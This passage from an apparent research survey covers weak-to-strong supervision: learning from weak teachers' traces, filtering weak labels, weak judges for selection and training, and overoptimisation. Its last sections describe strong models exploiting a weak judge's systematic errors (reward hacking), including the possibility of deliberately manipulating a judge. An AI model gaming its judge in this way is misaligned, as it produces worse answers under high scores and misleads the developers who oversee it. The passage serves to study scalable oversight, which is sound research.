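Yuan and colleagues also used teachers trained without reinforcement learning. Making these teachers larger, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, did not noticeably help the 7B student. The student scored 67.2% on MATH500 after learning from the 32B teacher and 71.2% after learning from the 1.5B reasoner, though the two teachers were about equally accurate on that test. On AMC, a set of 40 competition problems, the 32B teacher scored 42.5% and the 1.5B reasoner 27.5%. The student taught by the 32B teacher scored 40.0%, the same as before training, while the one taught by the reasoner scored 52.5%.

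The researchers concluded that a teacher's reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy. In support of this, training on only the wrong traces from the 1.5B teacher raised the 7B student's average over five benchmarks from 30.7% to 43.8%. The average reached 45.6% with all traces and 50.8% with only correct ones, so correct answers helped, but most of the improvement didn't depend on them.

One of their examples suggests how this can happen. The problem requires the last digit of 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. The weak teacher derived this sum correctly but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5, so its final answer was wrong. The untrained student chose the wrong formula. After training on weak traces, the student set the problem up as the teacher had and did the arithmetic correctly.

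In two other experiments, a teacher's accuracy alone did not determine how useful it was. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers each solved about 59% of problems, but one had learned to give shorter solutions. The student scored 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the concise one, perhaps because the shorter solutions left out steps that the smaller student needed. In *Allspark*, a small model contributed pieces of reasoning that helped a stronger model reach better answers, although the small model was not the better solver.

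### The part played by true answers

The results for correct traces depend on filtering against the true answers. A weak judge would accept some wrong traces and reject some right ones. The 1.5B teacher's answers on MATH500 were 59% right. If the judge from the running example filtered traces with that accuracy, 74% of the accepted traces would be right. For the 0.5B teacher, the share would rise from 32% to 49%. Students trained on the accepted traces would probably score between those trained on unfiltered traces and those trained only on correct ones. For the 0.5B teacher, that range runs from 52.0% to 69.2%, so the 7B student might still be worse than when it started.

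The teachers' own training also relied on true answers, because their reinforcement learning used problems from MATH. A small model without such training, or a person who reasons badly, might not write traces in the form that made the teachers' traces useful. Yuan and colleagues note that weak models may be unable to write well-structured reasoning in more complex fields.

The students trained with reinforcement learning also learned from true answers, so both cases compare imitation with selection by a perfect judge. The near tie between the two methods may not be typical, since *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation on Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

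### What a demonstration costs

Demonstrations from a small model take little compute. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations per token. A 1.5B teacher therefore needs about 3 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token solution. If a 7B student writes eight such solutions and a 1.5B judge reads them all, they use about 136 trillion operations in total, 45 times as many. With human supervisors, selection may take less time than demonstration, because people usually take longer to write an answer than to compare two.

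Yuan and colleagues report that training the 7B student on correct traces from the 1.5B teacher took one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning. But they downloaded a teacher already trained with reinforcement learning, and a developer who had to train one first would save less time. Long traces also increase the compute needed for each example. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, although a training set with 25–50% reasoning traces gave most of the benefit on tasks where reasoning helped.

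### Many cheap samples or a few expensive ones

A developer can also use the compute saved by sampling from a weaker model to generate more demonstrations. Bansal and colleagues compared data from a weaker model with data from a stronger one, using the same amount of compute to generate each. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smaller model could write three solutions with the compute the larger one needed for one, and the researchers kept every solution with a correct final answer.

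In the running example, three attempts by the weak model include a right answer 78% of the time, compared with 60% for a single attempt by the strong model. The experiment showed the same pattern. Given three samples to the larger model's one, the smaller Gemma model solved 11% more MATH problems and found 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. The 11% advantage shrank to 6% with 30 samples against 10, as the larger model had more chances to solve each problem. When the researchers inspected solutions themselves, the share that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning was about 7 percentage points higher for the smaller model.

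The researchers then fine-tuned the 27B model on each dataset. Training it on its own correct samples is selection with a perfect judge, and training it on the 9B model's correct samples is filtered imitation. On MATH, imitation gave a relative accuracy gain over selection of 5.8% with the smaller budget (equivalent to a rise from 40% to 42.3%) and 4.3% with the larger one. On GSM8K, the relative gains were 1.2% and 1.5%. Students trained on the 9B model's data did not use faulty reasoning more often. However, the 9B model's data gave worse results when each model wrote only one solution per problem.

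The smaller model's data also lost its advantage when solutions could not be checked against true answers. More than 65% of each model's unfiltered solutions were wrong, and the larger 27B model's data produced slightly better students. Gemini 1.5 Flash then judged the smaller model's solutions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the larger model's. Filtering with these judges reduced the share of wrong solutions to about 25%, but the larger model's data remained slightly better. Both judges were stronger than the models they judged, so a weak judge would probably do worse.

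The result was different when Flash and Pro wrote the solutions themselves. At 2024 prices, 35 solutions from Flash cost as much as one from Pro. Gemma students learned more from Flash's solutions, even without a filter. But Flash was hardly a weak supervisor, since its error rate was close to Pro's and the students were smaller models. For two of the three students, five unfiltered solutions per problem worked better than 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong ones.

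In the nearest recent retest, *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), models from the student's own family wrote training data that worked as well as data from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, or better, with 63–77% less computation. The larger models' data was more accurate but less like the student's own text, so the explanation differs from that of Bansal and colleagues, whose smaller model helped by covering more problems.

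*Synthetic Data RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a student on data written by a less capable model. When a 7B Qwen model replaced GPT-4o as the data writer, the student still outperformed the writer on six of eight tasks and matched it on the other two. This is another reason to use a cheap model to write training data, though it isn't evidence that imitating weak demonstrations works.

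### Filtering without true answers

Agreement between two models' answers can replace checking them against known correct answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) had a weak and a strong model solve the same problems and kept only those on which their final answers matched. In the running example, if each model's success is independent of the other's and they never give the same wrong answer, they agree on 24% of problems, and every matching answer is correct. Real models sometimes give the same wrong answer, and the filter keeps those problems too.

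Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the strong model on matching solutions from either or both models. They then used preference optimisation to steer it away from the weak model's errors. In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model overlooked "twice" and answered 15, so the strong model's solutions, which gave 25, became the preferred answers.

When Gemma 2B supervised Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, the first stage scored 27 points higher than training on all the weak solutions, and preference optimisation added another 8.5. Part of the improvement may come from including the strong model's own solutions rather than from better weak demonstrations.

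Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, checked the weak model against itself. It solved each problem ten times, and the researchers kept its most common answer if that answer appeared often enough. After fine-tuning on these, the strong model answered the discarded questions ten times each. Its consistent answers joined the training set, and the researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the strong model on the whole set. Accuracy changed as follows:

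| Models and test | All weak answers | Consistent weak answers | With discarded questions relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B supervising 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B supervising 70B, MATH | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek, 7B supervising 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek, 7B supervising 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Filtering gained 4 to 9 points, and relabelling the discarded questions added at most 2 more. For Llama 3 on MATH, the paper's text gives a starting score of 18.2%, but its PGR figures fit 27.2%.

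The filter's drawback is that it disproportionately removes hard questions, because a weak model is most consistent on easy ones. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Student accuracy rose and then fell, even though the remaining answers were increasingly accurate. Relabelling brought back many of the hard questions, but with answers by the strong model, so the final dataset is partly a product of selection by self-consistency.

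In three of the four cases, the student outperformed the same model trained on true solutions. The supervisors were finished chat models, and their solutions may have been easier to learn from than those supplied with the datasets. The reported scores are also the best across several thresholds, and a developer would need some true answers to find the best threshold.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use weak labels only where the strong model needs them. They train the strong model to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When its estimate is above 80%, it learns from its own answer. Below that, it learns from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With a 14B Qwen student, this method beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points in six comparisons, and the best rival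 method by 0.1 to 2.4 points. All the tasks were yes-or-no questions, and they trained the estimator on true answers to questions in other datasets. The method might not work as well for long answers, where a student can know most of what it needs and still make a mistake.

Filtering weak labels can also reduce the amount of data needed to train a judge. In *DC-W2S* (2026), a judge of reasoning steps in biology scored 64.5% on a combined measure of errors after training on 100,000 selected weak labels, compared with 64.0% after training on all 351,000.

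### When imitation is the better choice

The break-even rule for selection can put the results of Yuan and colleagues on the same scale as a weak judge. Their 7B student started at 60.2%, close to the 60% in the running example. This is the ratio of true to false acceptances (t/f) at which choosing among the untrained student's answers would match each kind of imitation:

| Demonstrations | Student after imitation | t/f needed to match it |
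|---|---|---|
| 0.5B teacher, all traces | 52.0% | 0.7 |
| 0.5B teacher, correct traces | 69.2% | 1.5 |
| 1.5B teacher, all traces | 71.2% | 1.6 |
| 1.5B teacher, correct traces | 79.0% | 2.5 |

Selecting with the judge in the running example, which has a t/f of 2, would work better than imitating all of the 1.5B teacher's traces, but not better than imitating only the correct ones. The rule's simplifying assumptions favour selection, so on real problems, or with only one attempt per question, imitation would work better than selection even with somewhat better judges than the rule implies.

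Imitation therefore makes most sense when the strong model has an ability it seldom uses, the weak model reliably shows how to use it, and the available judge is poor. The teacher's accuracy still matters, since unfiltered traces helped when the 1.5B teacher was about as accurate as the student and hurt when the 0.5B teacher was much less accurate. If the strong model already reasons well, weak traces do little to improve the form of its reasoning and can still teach it mistakes.

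A developer can test for a missing behaviour by reading a few hundred of the strong model's samples. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the developer can try to bring it out with examples in the prompt before training on demonstrations. If training is necessary, it may not have to change the model much. Li and colleagues taught their 32B student to write long reasoning by updating fewer than 5% of its parameters, and 7,000 traces worked about as well as 17,000. The judge can then choose among the trained student's answers. If the judge in the running example kept the same acceptance rates, it would raise the score of the student trained on all of the 1.5B teacher's traces from 71% to about 83%.

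## How accurate does the weak judge have to be?

The accuracy a weak judge needs depends on how the developer uses its verdicts and how often the strong model is right. In one controlled test, a judge that was wrong at random 10% of the time eliminated almost half of the benefit of choosing among 32 answers but did no measurable harm when used in training. Language-model judges' errors are less random, and these judges tend to miss more mistakes as the model they are judging gets stronger.

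### Corrupting a perfect grader

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) started with a perfect judge and made it worse by known amounts. OLMo 2, a base model with one billion parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and a program judged them by comparing each final answer with the true one. Hou either reversed a fixed share of the program's verdicts at random or had it check only the answer's format.

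| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 20.9% |
| Majority vote over 32 samples, no judge | 45.5% |
| Best of 32, perfect judge | 77.2% |
| Best of 32, 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Best of 32, 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Best of 32, 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Best of 32, format check only | 21.3% |

The perfect judge reached the coverage ceiling by definition. The judge with 10% errors beat majority voting by less than 8 points, and the judge with 30% errors did 17 points worse than majority voting. Yet the judge with 30% errors accepted right answers 2.3 times as often as wrong ones, a slightly better ratio than the judge in the running example. Weighted voting might have made better use of this judge, since random errors tend to cancel when many solutions share a final answer.

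The format check was useless because nearly every answer passed it. When Hou tested the same model and prompt on the full GSM8K test set, all of the right answers and 93% of the wrong ones had the required format.

### Why the filtering rule is too optimistic

The filtering rule multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f. Applied to the average success rate of 20.9%, it predicts a success rate of 70% when the judge errs 10% of the time and 38% when it errs 30% of the time. Both predictions are well above the measured scores. Hou doesn't make this comparison, but the published figures suggest that most of the shortfall comes from differences between questions.

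On 23% of the questions, none of the 32 samples was right, so any answer the judge accepted was wrong. Selection does nearly as badly when only a few samples are right. If exactly one of the 32 is right, a perfect judge would always find it, but a judge with a 10% error rate will accept about three wrong answers as well, and the chosen answer will be right only about 27% of the time.

An invented mix of questions shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model never solves 23% of the questions, solves 44% of them one time in ten, and solves the other 33% half the time. Its average is still 20.9%, but applying the rule to each group separately now predicts 52% at a 10% error rate and 32% at a 30% error rate, much closer to the measured 53.1% and 28.7%. The remaining differences could be due to chance in a sample of 512 questions.

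A developer who knows only the judge's error rates and the model's average score will therefore overestimate how much selection can help. The judge has to be most accurate on questions where correct samples are rare, which are also the questions where a better answer would be most valuable.

### The same errors in training

Hou also used the corrupted judges as rewards, training the same model for 80 steps with GRPO in groups of eight answers. Training with the perfect judge raised accuracy on the test questions from 18.3% to 44.4%. Two runs with 10% errors reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so the noise did not measurably reduce accuracy.

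With the format check as the reward, the two runs reached only 26.0% and 22.5%. About 97% of the answers then had the required format, so the reward was near its maximum even though most of the answers were wrong.

Hou had results for the judge with 30% errors only on a validation set. The model gave its most probable answers on this set and scored 42.3% before training. After 60 steps, it scored 51.7% with the perfect judge and 51.6% with a judge that made 10% errors. Two runs with 30% errors reached 48.1% and 50.1%, which is 61% and 83% of the perfect judge's gain. In selection, a judge with 30% errors achieved only 14% of the perfect judge's gain.

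These shares make training look a little better relative to selection, because each use of the judge is compared with its own best result. With a 10% error rate, selection still added 32 points, more than the 26 that training added with a perfect judge. But selection needed 32 samples per question, and the two tests used different questions. There was only one training run with the perfect judge, so the full training gain is uncertain.

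Training tolerates random errors by the judge better than selection does because it pools many verdicts. Each step used 32 groups of eight answers. A reversed verdict pushes the model in an arbitrary direction, while the real difference between right and wrong answers pushes it the same way at every step. In selection, a wrong answer that the judge picks goes straight to the user.

Hou also gives a mathematical reason. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let ε be the share of verdicts reversed. The expected reward is

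(1 − 2ε)r + ε

If the judge mislabels 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the model still does best by giving right answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Hou argues that this exactly cancels the shift and scaling caused by the judge's errors, leaving only some extra variance.

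That would be true if each answer received its expected reward, but the verdicts are 0 or 1, and their standard deviation doesn't shrink with the gap. According to the formula from Rad and colleagues, a 10% error rate slows learning by about a quarter when a fifth of the samples are right, and a 30% error rate slows it by two-thirds. Hou used the Adam optimiser, which rescales small gradients and may offset part of this slowdown.

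Both explanations hold only for random errors, not for mistakes that a judge repeats every time.

### Harder questions and stronger writers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of real judges in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 others with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and then accepted or rejected the answer, without seeing the correct one.

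The judges rejected more right answers as the questions got harder, but the rate at which they accepted wrong answers showed no consistent trend. This seems to be because a judge often solves the problem itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. On hard questions, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own working for 39% of the right answers it rejected.

In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. A model with three billion parameters correctly found that the bags end up the same with probability 1/3. When GPT-4o judged this answer, it noted that moving back either of two of Bob's six balls would make the bags match, but it counted only one of them, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

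The judge accepted wrong answers more often when a stronger model had written them. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only questions that every model sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's errors weren't simply on harder questions. Even if the judge accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its t/f would be only 1.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 64%.

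Weaker models' wrong answers more often contained errors that a reader could spot without solving the problem, such as contradictions, bad arithmetic or a missing final answer. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly listed one case as giving an odd sum, then counted that case as even and concluded that the answer was 100%. When stronger models were wrong, they tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it.

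Some of the effect may be leniency, since the judges also accepted right answers slightly more often when they came from stronger models. Adjusting the thresholds removed a similar difference in Iyengar's data, but the judges here gave verdicts rather than scores, so a developer would have no threshold to adjust.

Zhou and colleagues found that selection helps less as the model improves. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B led the 9B version by 10.3 points before selection and by 2.5 points with GPT-4o judging both. They present this as a way to save money by using a small generator, but it is a bad sign for weak supervision, where the judge has to catch a strong model's mistakes.

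A judge trained on weak models' answers can also become less accurate when it judges stronger models' answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models to pick the right answer from pairs containing one right and one wrong answer by the same model. The answers came from models that solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on answers from models that solved 42–50%. Across three training methods, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

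Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, but it required knowing which answers were right. The judge that Ye and colleagues used with DPO may have lost accuracy in a similar way, although a few points would not fully explain its poor results.

### When a small judge is good enough

Zhou and colleagues summarised each judge by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. For the judge in the running example, this is (80% + 60%) / 2, or 70%, compared with 50% for a judge that guesses.

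Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but the relationship depended on difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems, judges levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but their balanced accuracy was about the same, at roughly 70%.
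- On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. A model can know the answer and still fail to find the flaw in someone else's argument.

The researchers also compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as judges for selection. Qwen2.5-7B came close to GPT-4o on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the answers came from strong models, but in those cases neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. Easy problems left little room for improvement, and both judges were poor on hard ones. GPT-4o was worth its extra cost mainly on problems of medium difficulty.

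It is risky to conclude from a near tie between two judges that the weak one is good enough, because both may be equally unhelpful. A better test is to measure how often each judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones on a few hundred of the strong model's own answers, if the developer can find out which are right.

### Comparing answers side by side

A developer may be able to get better selections from the same judge by changing what it is asked to do. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, write 64 solutions to each of 256 competition mathematics problems and then choose among its own solutions. The model either scored the solutions one at a time or compared up to 16 at once in a knockout tournament.

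| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average single solution | 60.0% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| Separate 72B reward model | 66.8% |
| QwQ scoring solutions one at a time | 69.1% |
| QwQ comparing solutions, one tournament | 72.1% |
| QwQ comparing solutions, vote over eight tournaments | 73.4% |
| Coverage | 85.2% |

Scoring solutions individually was barely better than majority voting, but comparing them added another 3 points. When two solutions have different answers, at least one is wrong, and the judge can look for the step where they diverge. The reward model did worse than majority voting despite being more than twice the size of QwQ. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to its having been trained on a different kind of solution.

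The judge here was exactly as strong as the writer. A weaker judge might gain less from comparisons, since it has to follow several strong solutions at once.

### Combining many imperfect judges

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tried to combine many weak judges into one good one. Their judges were 33 reward models and prompted language models, whose success at picking right answers differed by up to 37.5 points. Simple averaging made poor use of the better judges. Selecting answers by the average score of ten highly ranked reward models gave a right answer 69.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for taking the first sample.

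Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to better judges. It converts every score into an accept-or-reject verdict and discards judges with little useful signal. It then has to estimate t and f for each remaining judge, mostly without knowing which answers are right. It does this from how often the judges agree. If judges i and j make independent errors, the chance that both accept an answer is

p tᵢtⱼ + (1 − p) fᵢfⱼ

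Two judges like the one in the running example each accept 64% of all answers. They would both accept the same answer 44.8% of the time, compared with 41% if their verdicts were unrelated, because both respond to whether the answer is right. The excess equals p(1 − p)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ), so it is larger for judges that separate right answers from wrong ones well. With at least three judges, we can work out how good each judge is from the excess for each pair, provided that most are better than chance.

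Weaver looks for the rates that best fit all these agreements and the share of answers each judge accepts. It then applies the filtering rule once per judge. An acceptance multiplies the odds by t/f and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Here are the results with Llama 3.3 70B writing 100 answers to each question:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
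| First sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver beat majority voting by 15.5 points on average and came within about 4 points of the ceiling. The single reward model in the table ranked highest on a public benchmark but wasn't the best one for these questions. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the true answers to pick the best judge for each dataset, adding more judges to that one gained at most 8.5 points.

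The method still needs some known answers to estimate p and to set the score that counts as an acceptance. With a fixed threshold for the reward models, the average was 79.0%. It rose to 84.5% when the researchers used true answers for 1% of the questions and to 87.5% with 5%. The main text describes a 1% sample, but the headline figure is closer to the 5% result. The sample also came from the test questions, and a developer supervising a model on tasks too hard for anyone to mark would have no such sample.

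Weaver will also give too much weight to several judges that accept the same wrong answers, because it treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Iyengar's judges often made the same mistakes, so the assumption that judges err independently can fail badly.

In this paper "weak" means imperfect, and many of the judges were not weaker than the generator. The judges ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the largest were about the same size as the 70-billion-parameter generator. In a second experiment, the generator and all the judges had at most about 8 billion parameters, and Weaver raised accuracy from 57.2% with majority voting to 70.0%. Neither experiment used only small judges with a large generator.

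One small judge did work for the 70B model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter network to predict Weaver's combined scores on 80% of the questions in a dataset, then tested it on the rest. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. A judge can evidently be this small if it learns from many similar answers that larger judges have already marked.

### Small judges of open-ended text

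All of these experiments used questions with a definite right answer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) tested judges of different sizes on open-ended text. A student model writes several answers, and a fixed judge model computes the probability of each token in them instead of giving a verdict. GRPO then trains the student to write answers to which the judge assigns higher probability.

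The student was a base version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The judges had between 270 million and four billion parameters, and one control had random weights. Larger language models compared the trained student's answers to 805 prompts with those of the untrained student, counting ties as half a win:

| Judge used in training | Win rate against the untrained student |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 55.8% |
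| Lowest result with a real judge | About 59% |
| The student's own original model | 63.0% |
| Largest judge, 4B | 70.0% |

The smallest judge, with 270 million parameters, did worst of the real judges, and results generally improved with size. The random control also beat the untrained student, scoring 55.8%, so only improvement beyond that can come from what the judge had learned. For the smallest judge, that improvement is about 3 points, which could be chance with 805 prompts.

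The 270M model was the only judge smaller than the student, but it may not have been weaker at this task, because it had been instruction-tuned while the student had only been trained to continue text. So the experiment shows that better judges give better results, but it provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can improve a stronger model.

The reward also mixes selection with imitation. Gorbett and Shirazi show that, for whole answers, maximising it minimises the reverse KL divergence from the student to the judge, apart from a term that makes the student's answers less varied. They mention a penalty that keeps the student near its starting point, but set its weight to zero in their listed settings. If the judge is weaker than the student, this reward could pull the student down towards the judge's level.

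### Is judging easier than producing?

Judging a solution often takes less work than writing one. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 482 tokens to solve a problem and 193 to judge a solution by Qwen3-4B. Zhou and colleagues found that the two approaches were about equally accurate. Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its judge, while GPT-4o scored 95.2% when it solved the problems itself.

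Whether judging takes less skill depends partly on how many answers are possible. Consider a judge that solves each problem itself, accepts only matching answers and is right 40% of the time. If its wrong answers fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong options and are independent of the writer's, then t is 40% and f is 60% / (k − 1):

| Possible answers | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | t/f |
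|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 7% | 6.0 |

The judge solves problems equally well in every row. Selecting with it makes the answers worse on yes-or-no questions, but it filters out wrong answers well when there are ten options, because two models seldom give the same wrong answer by chance. Judging can therefore be easier than producing an answer, even for a judge that can only compare an answer with its own. When models tend to make the same mistakes, f is higher and the advantage shrinks.

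Average accuracy again doesn't show how a judge does on hard questions. A judge that is right on 40% of problems may be right nearly every time on some and never on others. Zhou and colleagues found that their judges did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions, some of which had only three options. On a three-option question, a judge that never finds the right option rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, because it has only two wrong options to choose from. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%. The researchers did not find worse-than-chance judging in mathematics or on questions with ten options.

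A judge that compares each answer with its own will reject the right answers to problems it can't solve, however large the answer space. To judge those problems, it needs a way to check an answer without producing one, such as multiplying two factors or running a program on test inputs. The claim that judging is easier than solving holds best for tasks with such a check. It is weakest for hard problems where wrong solutions have no visible flaw, and strong models write more of these solutions.

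Factual writing has a similar problem. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model trained by Gorbett and Shirazi correctly named Canberra, then wrongly added that it is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. The answer is fluent and consistent, so a judge has to know some geography, or look it up, to find the errors.

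## What goes wrong when a strong model is trained hard against a weak judge?

A strong model trained hard against a weak judge can earn nearly the highest possible score while its answers get worse. Training rewards whatever the judge overrates, including kinds of answers that were too rare at the start for the developer to notice. A model trained to imitate weak demonstrations copies the weak model's mistakes, but it isn't rewarded for finding new ones.

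### Errors that wash out and errors that spread

Random errors, such as Hou's reversed verdicts, only dilute the training signal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model of this. Suppose the judge's score is the answer's true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. When the score rises, the expected share of the rise that is real is

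Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise in the judge's scores varies as much as the quality of the answers does, half of the rise in score reflects better answers. A higher score still means a better answer on average, however hard the developer selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same error to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

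A systematic error correlates with a feature the model can learn, such as an answer's length or the question's topic. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared systematic errors with arbitrary ones by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader accepted about 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary code computed from the question and answer. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions. The models had memorised individual wrong answers that the grader accepted, and this didn't help them get wrong answers accepted on other questions.

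A judge's errors spread much further when they affect a whole kind of question. A strict nine-billion-parameter judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave in training about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known. A separate test changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, in a training set of 750 questions. The model said "I don't know" 5% of the time when the grader accepted all 12 and 90% of the time when it rejected them all.

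The model still knew the capitals, since it gave 94% of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". These errors were false rejections, and false approvals might spread differently. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, so a grader's preference for a form of answer can spread too.

### A rare answer with the highest score

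Suppose 1% of all samples in the running example are wrong in a way that the judge always scores highest, such as citing an impressive theorem that doesn't exist. The judge scores the other samples as before.

The usual measurements would barely reveal the problem. The judge's false acceptance rate rises from 40% to 41.5%, and the filtering rule still predicts that 74% of accepted answers are right. But best-of-n picks the overrated kind of answer whenever it appears:

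| Samples (n) | Chance that the overrated kind appears | Chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 72% |
| 16 | 15% | 64% |
| 64 | 47% | 40% |
| 256 | 92% | 6% |

Four samples give the best result. With 256, the strong model almost certainly produces a correct answer, but the judge almost never selects it.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves more generally that the outcome depends mainly on the judge's accuracy among the answers it scores highest. If a judge ranks the worst 10% of answers in reverse order, heavy selection loses almost nothing, because it never picks from them. If the judge ranks the best 10% in reverse, heavy selection picks answers at the 90th percentile instead of the best ones. The outcome in the example above is much worse because the judge gives bad answers the highest scores.

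### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a model moves away from its reference policy. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as an inexpensive substitute for human opinion. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against these judges, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

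True quality, as scored by the large reward model, first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, these formulas fit the results:

Best-of-n: quality gain = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: quality gain = d(α − β log d)

α and β depend on the judge and the method. (This β is not the β in DPO.) α describes the early improvement in quality, and β describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce that improvement as d grows. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or about 1,400 samples, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it held when they tested it with 60,000.

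Larger judges had a smaller β, so the model could train longer against them before quality fell. Training the judges on more data also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same risk under both methods.

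The size of the model being trained had surprisingly little effect on how far it could be trained before quality fell. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from the judge, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring for weak supervision, although the evidence comes from two small models. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge.

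Quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the judge's errors relate to quality.

### Recent measurements

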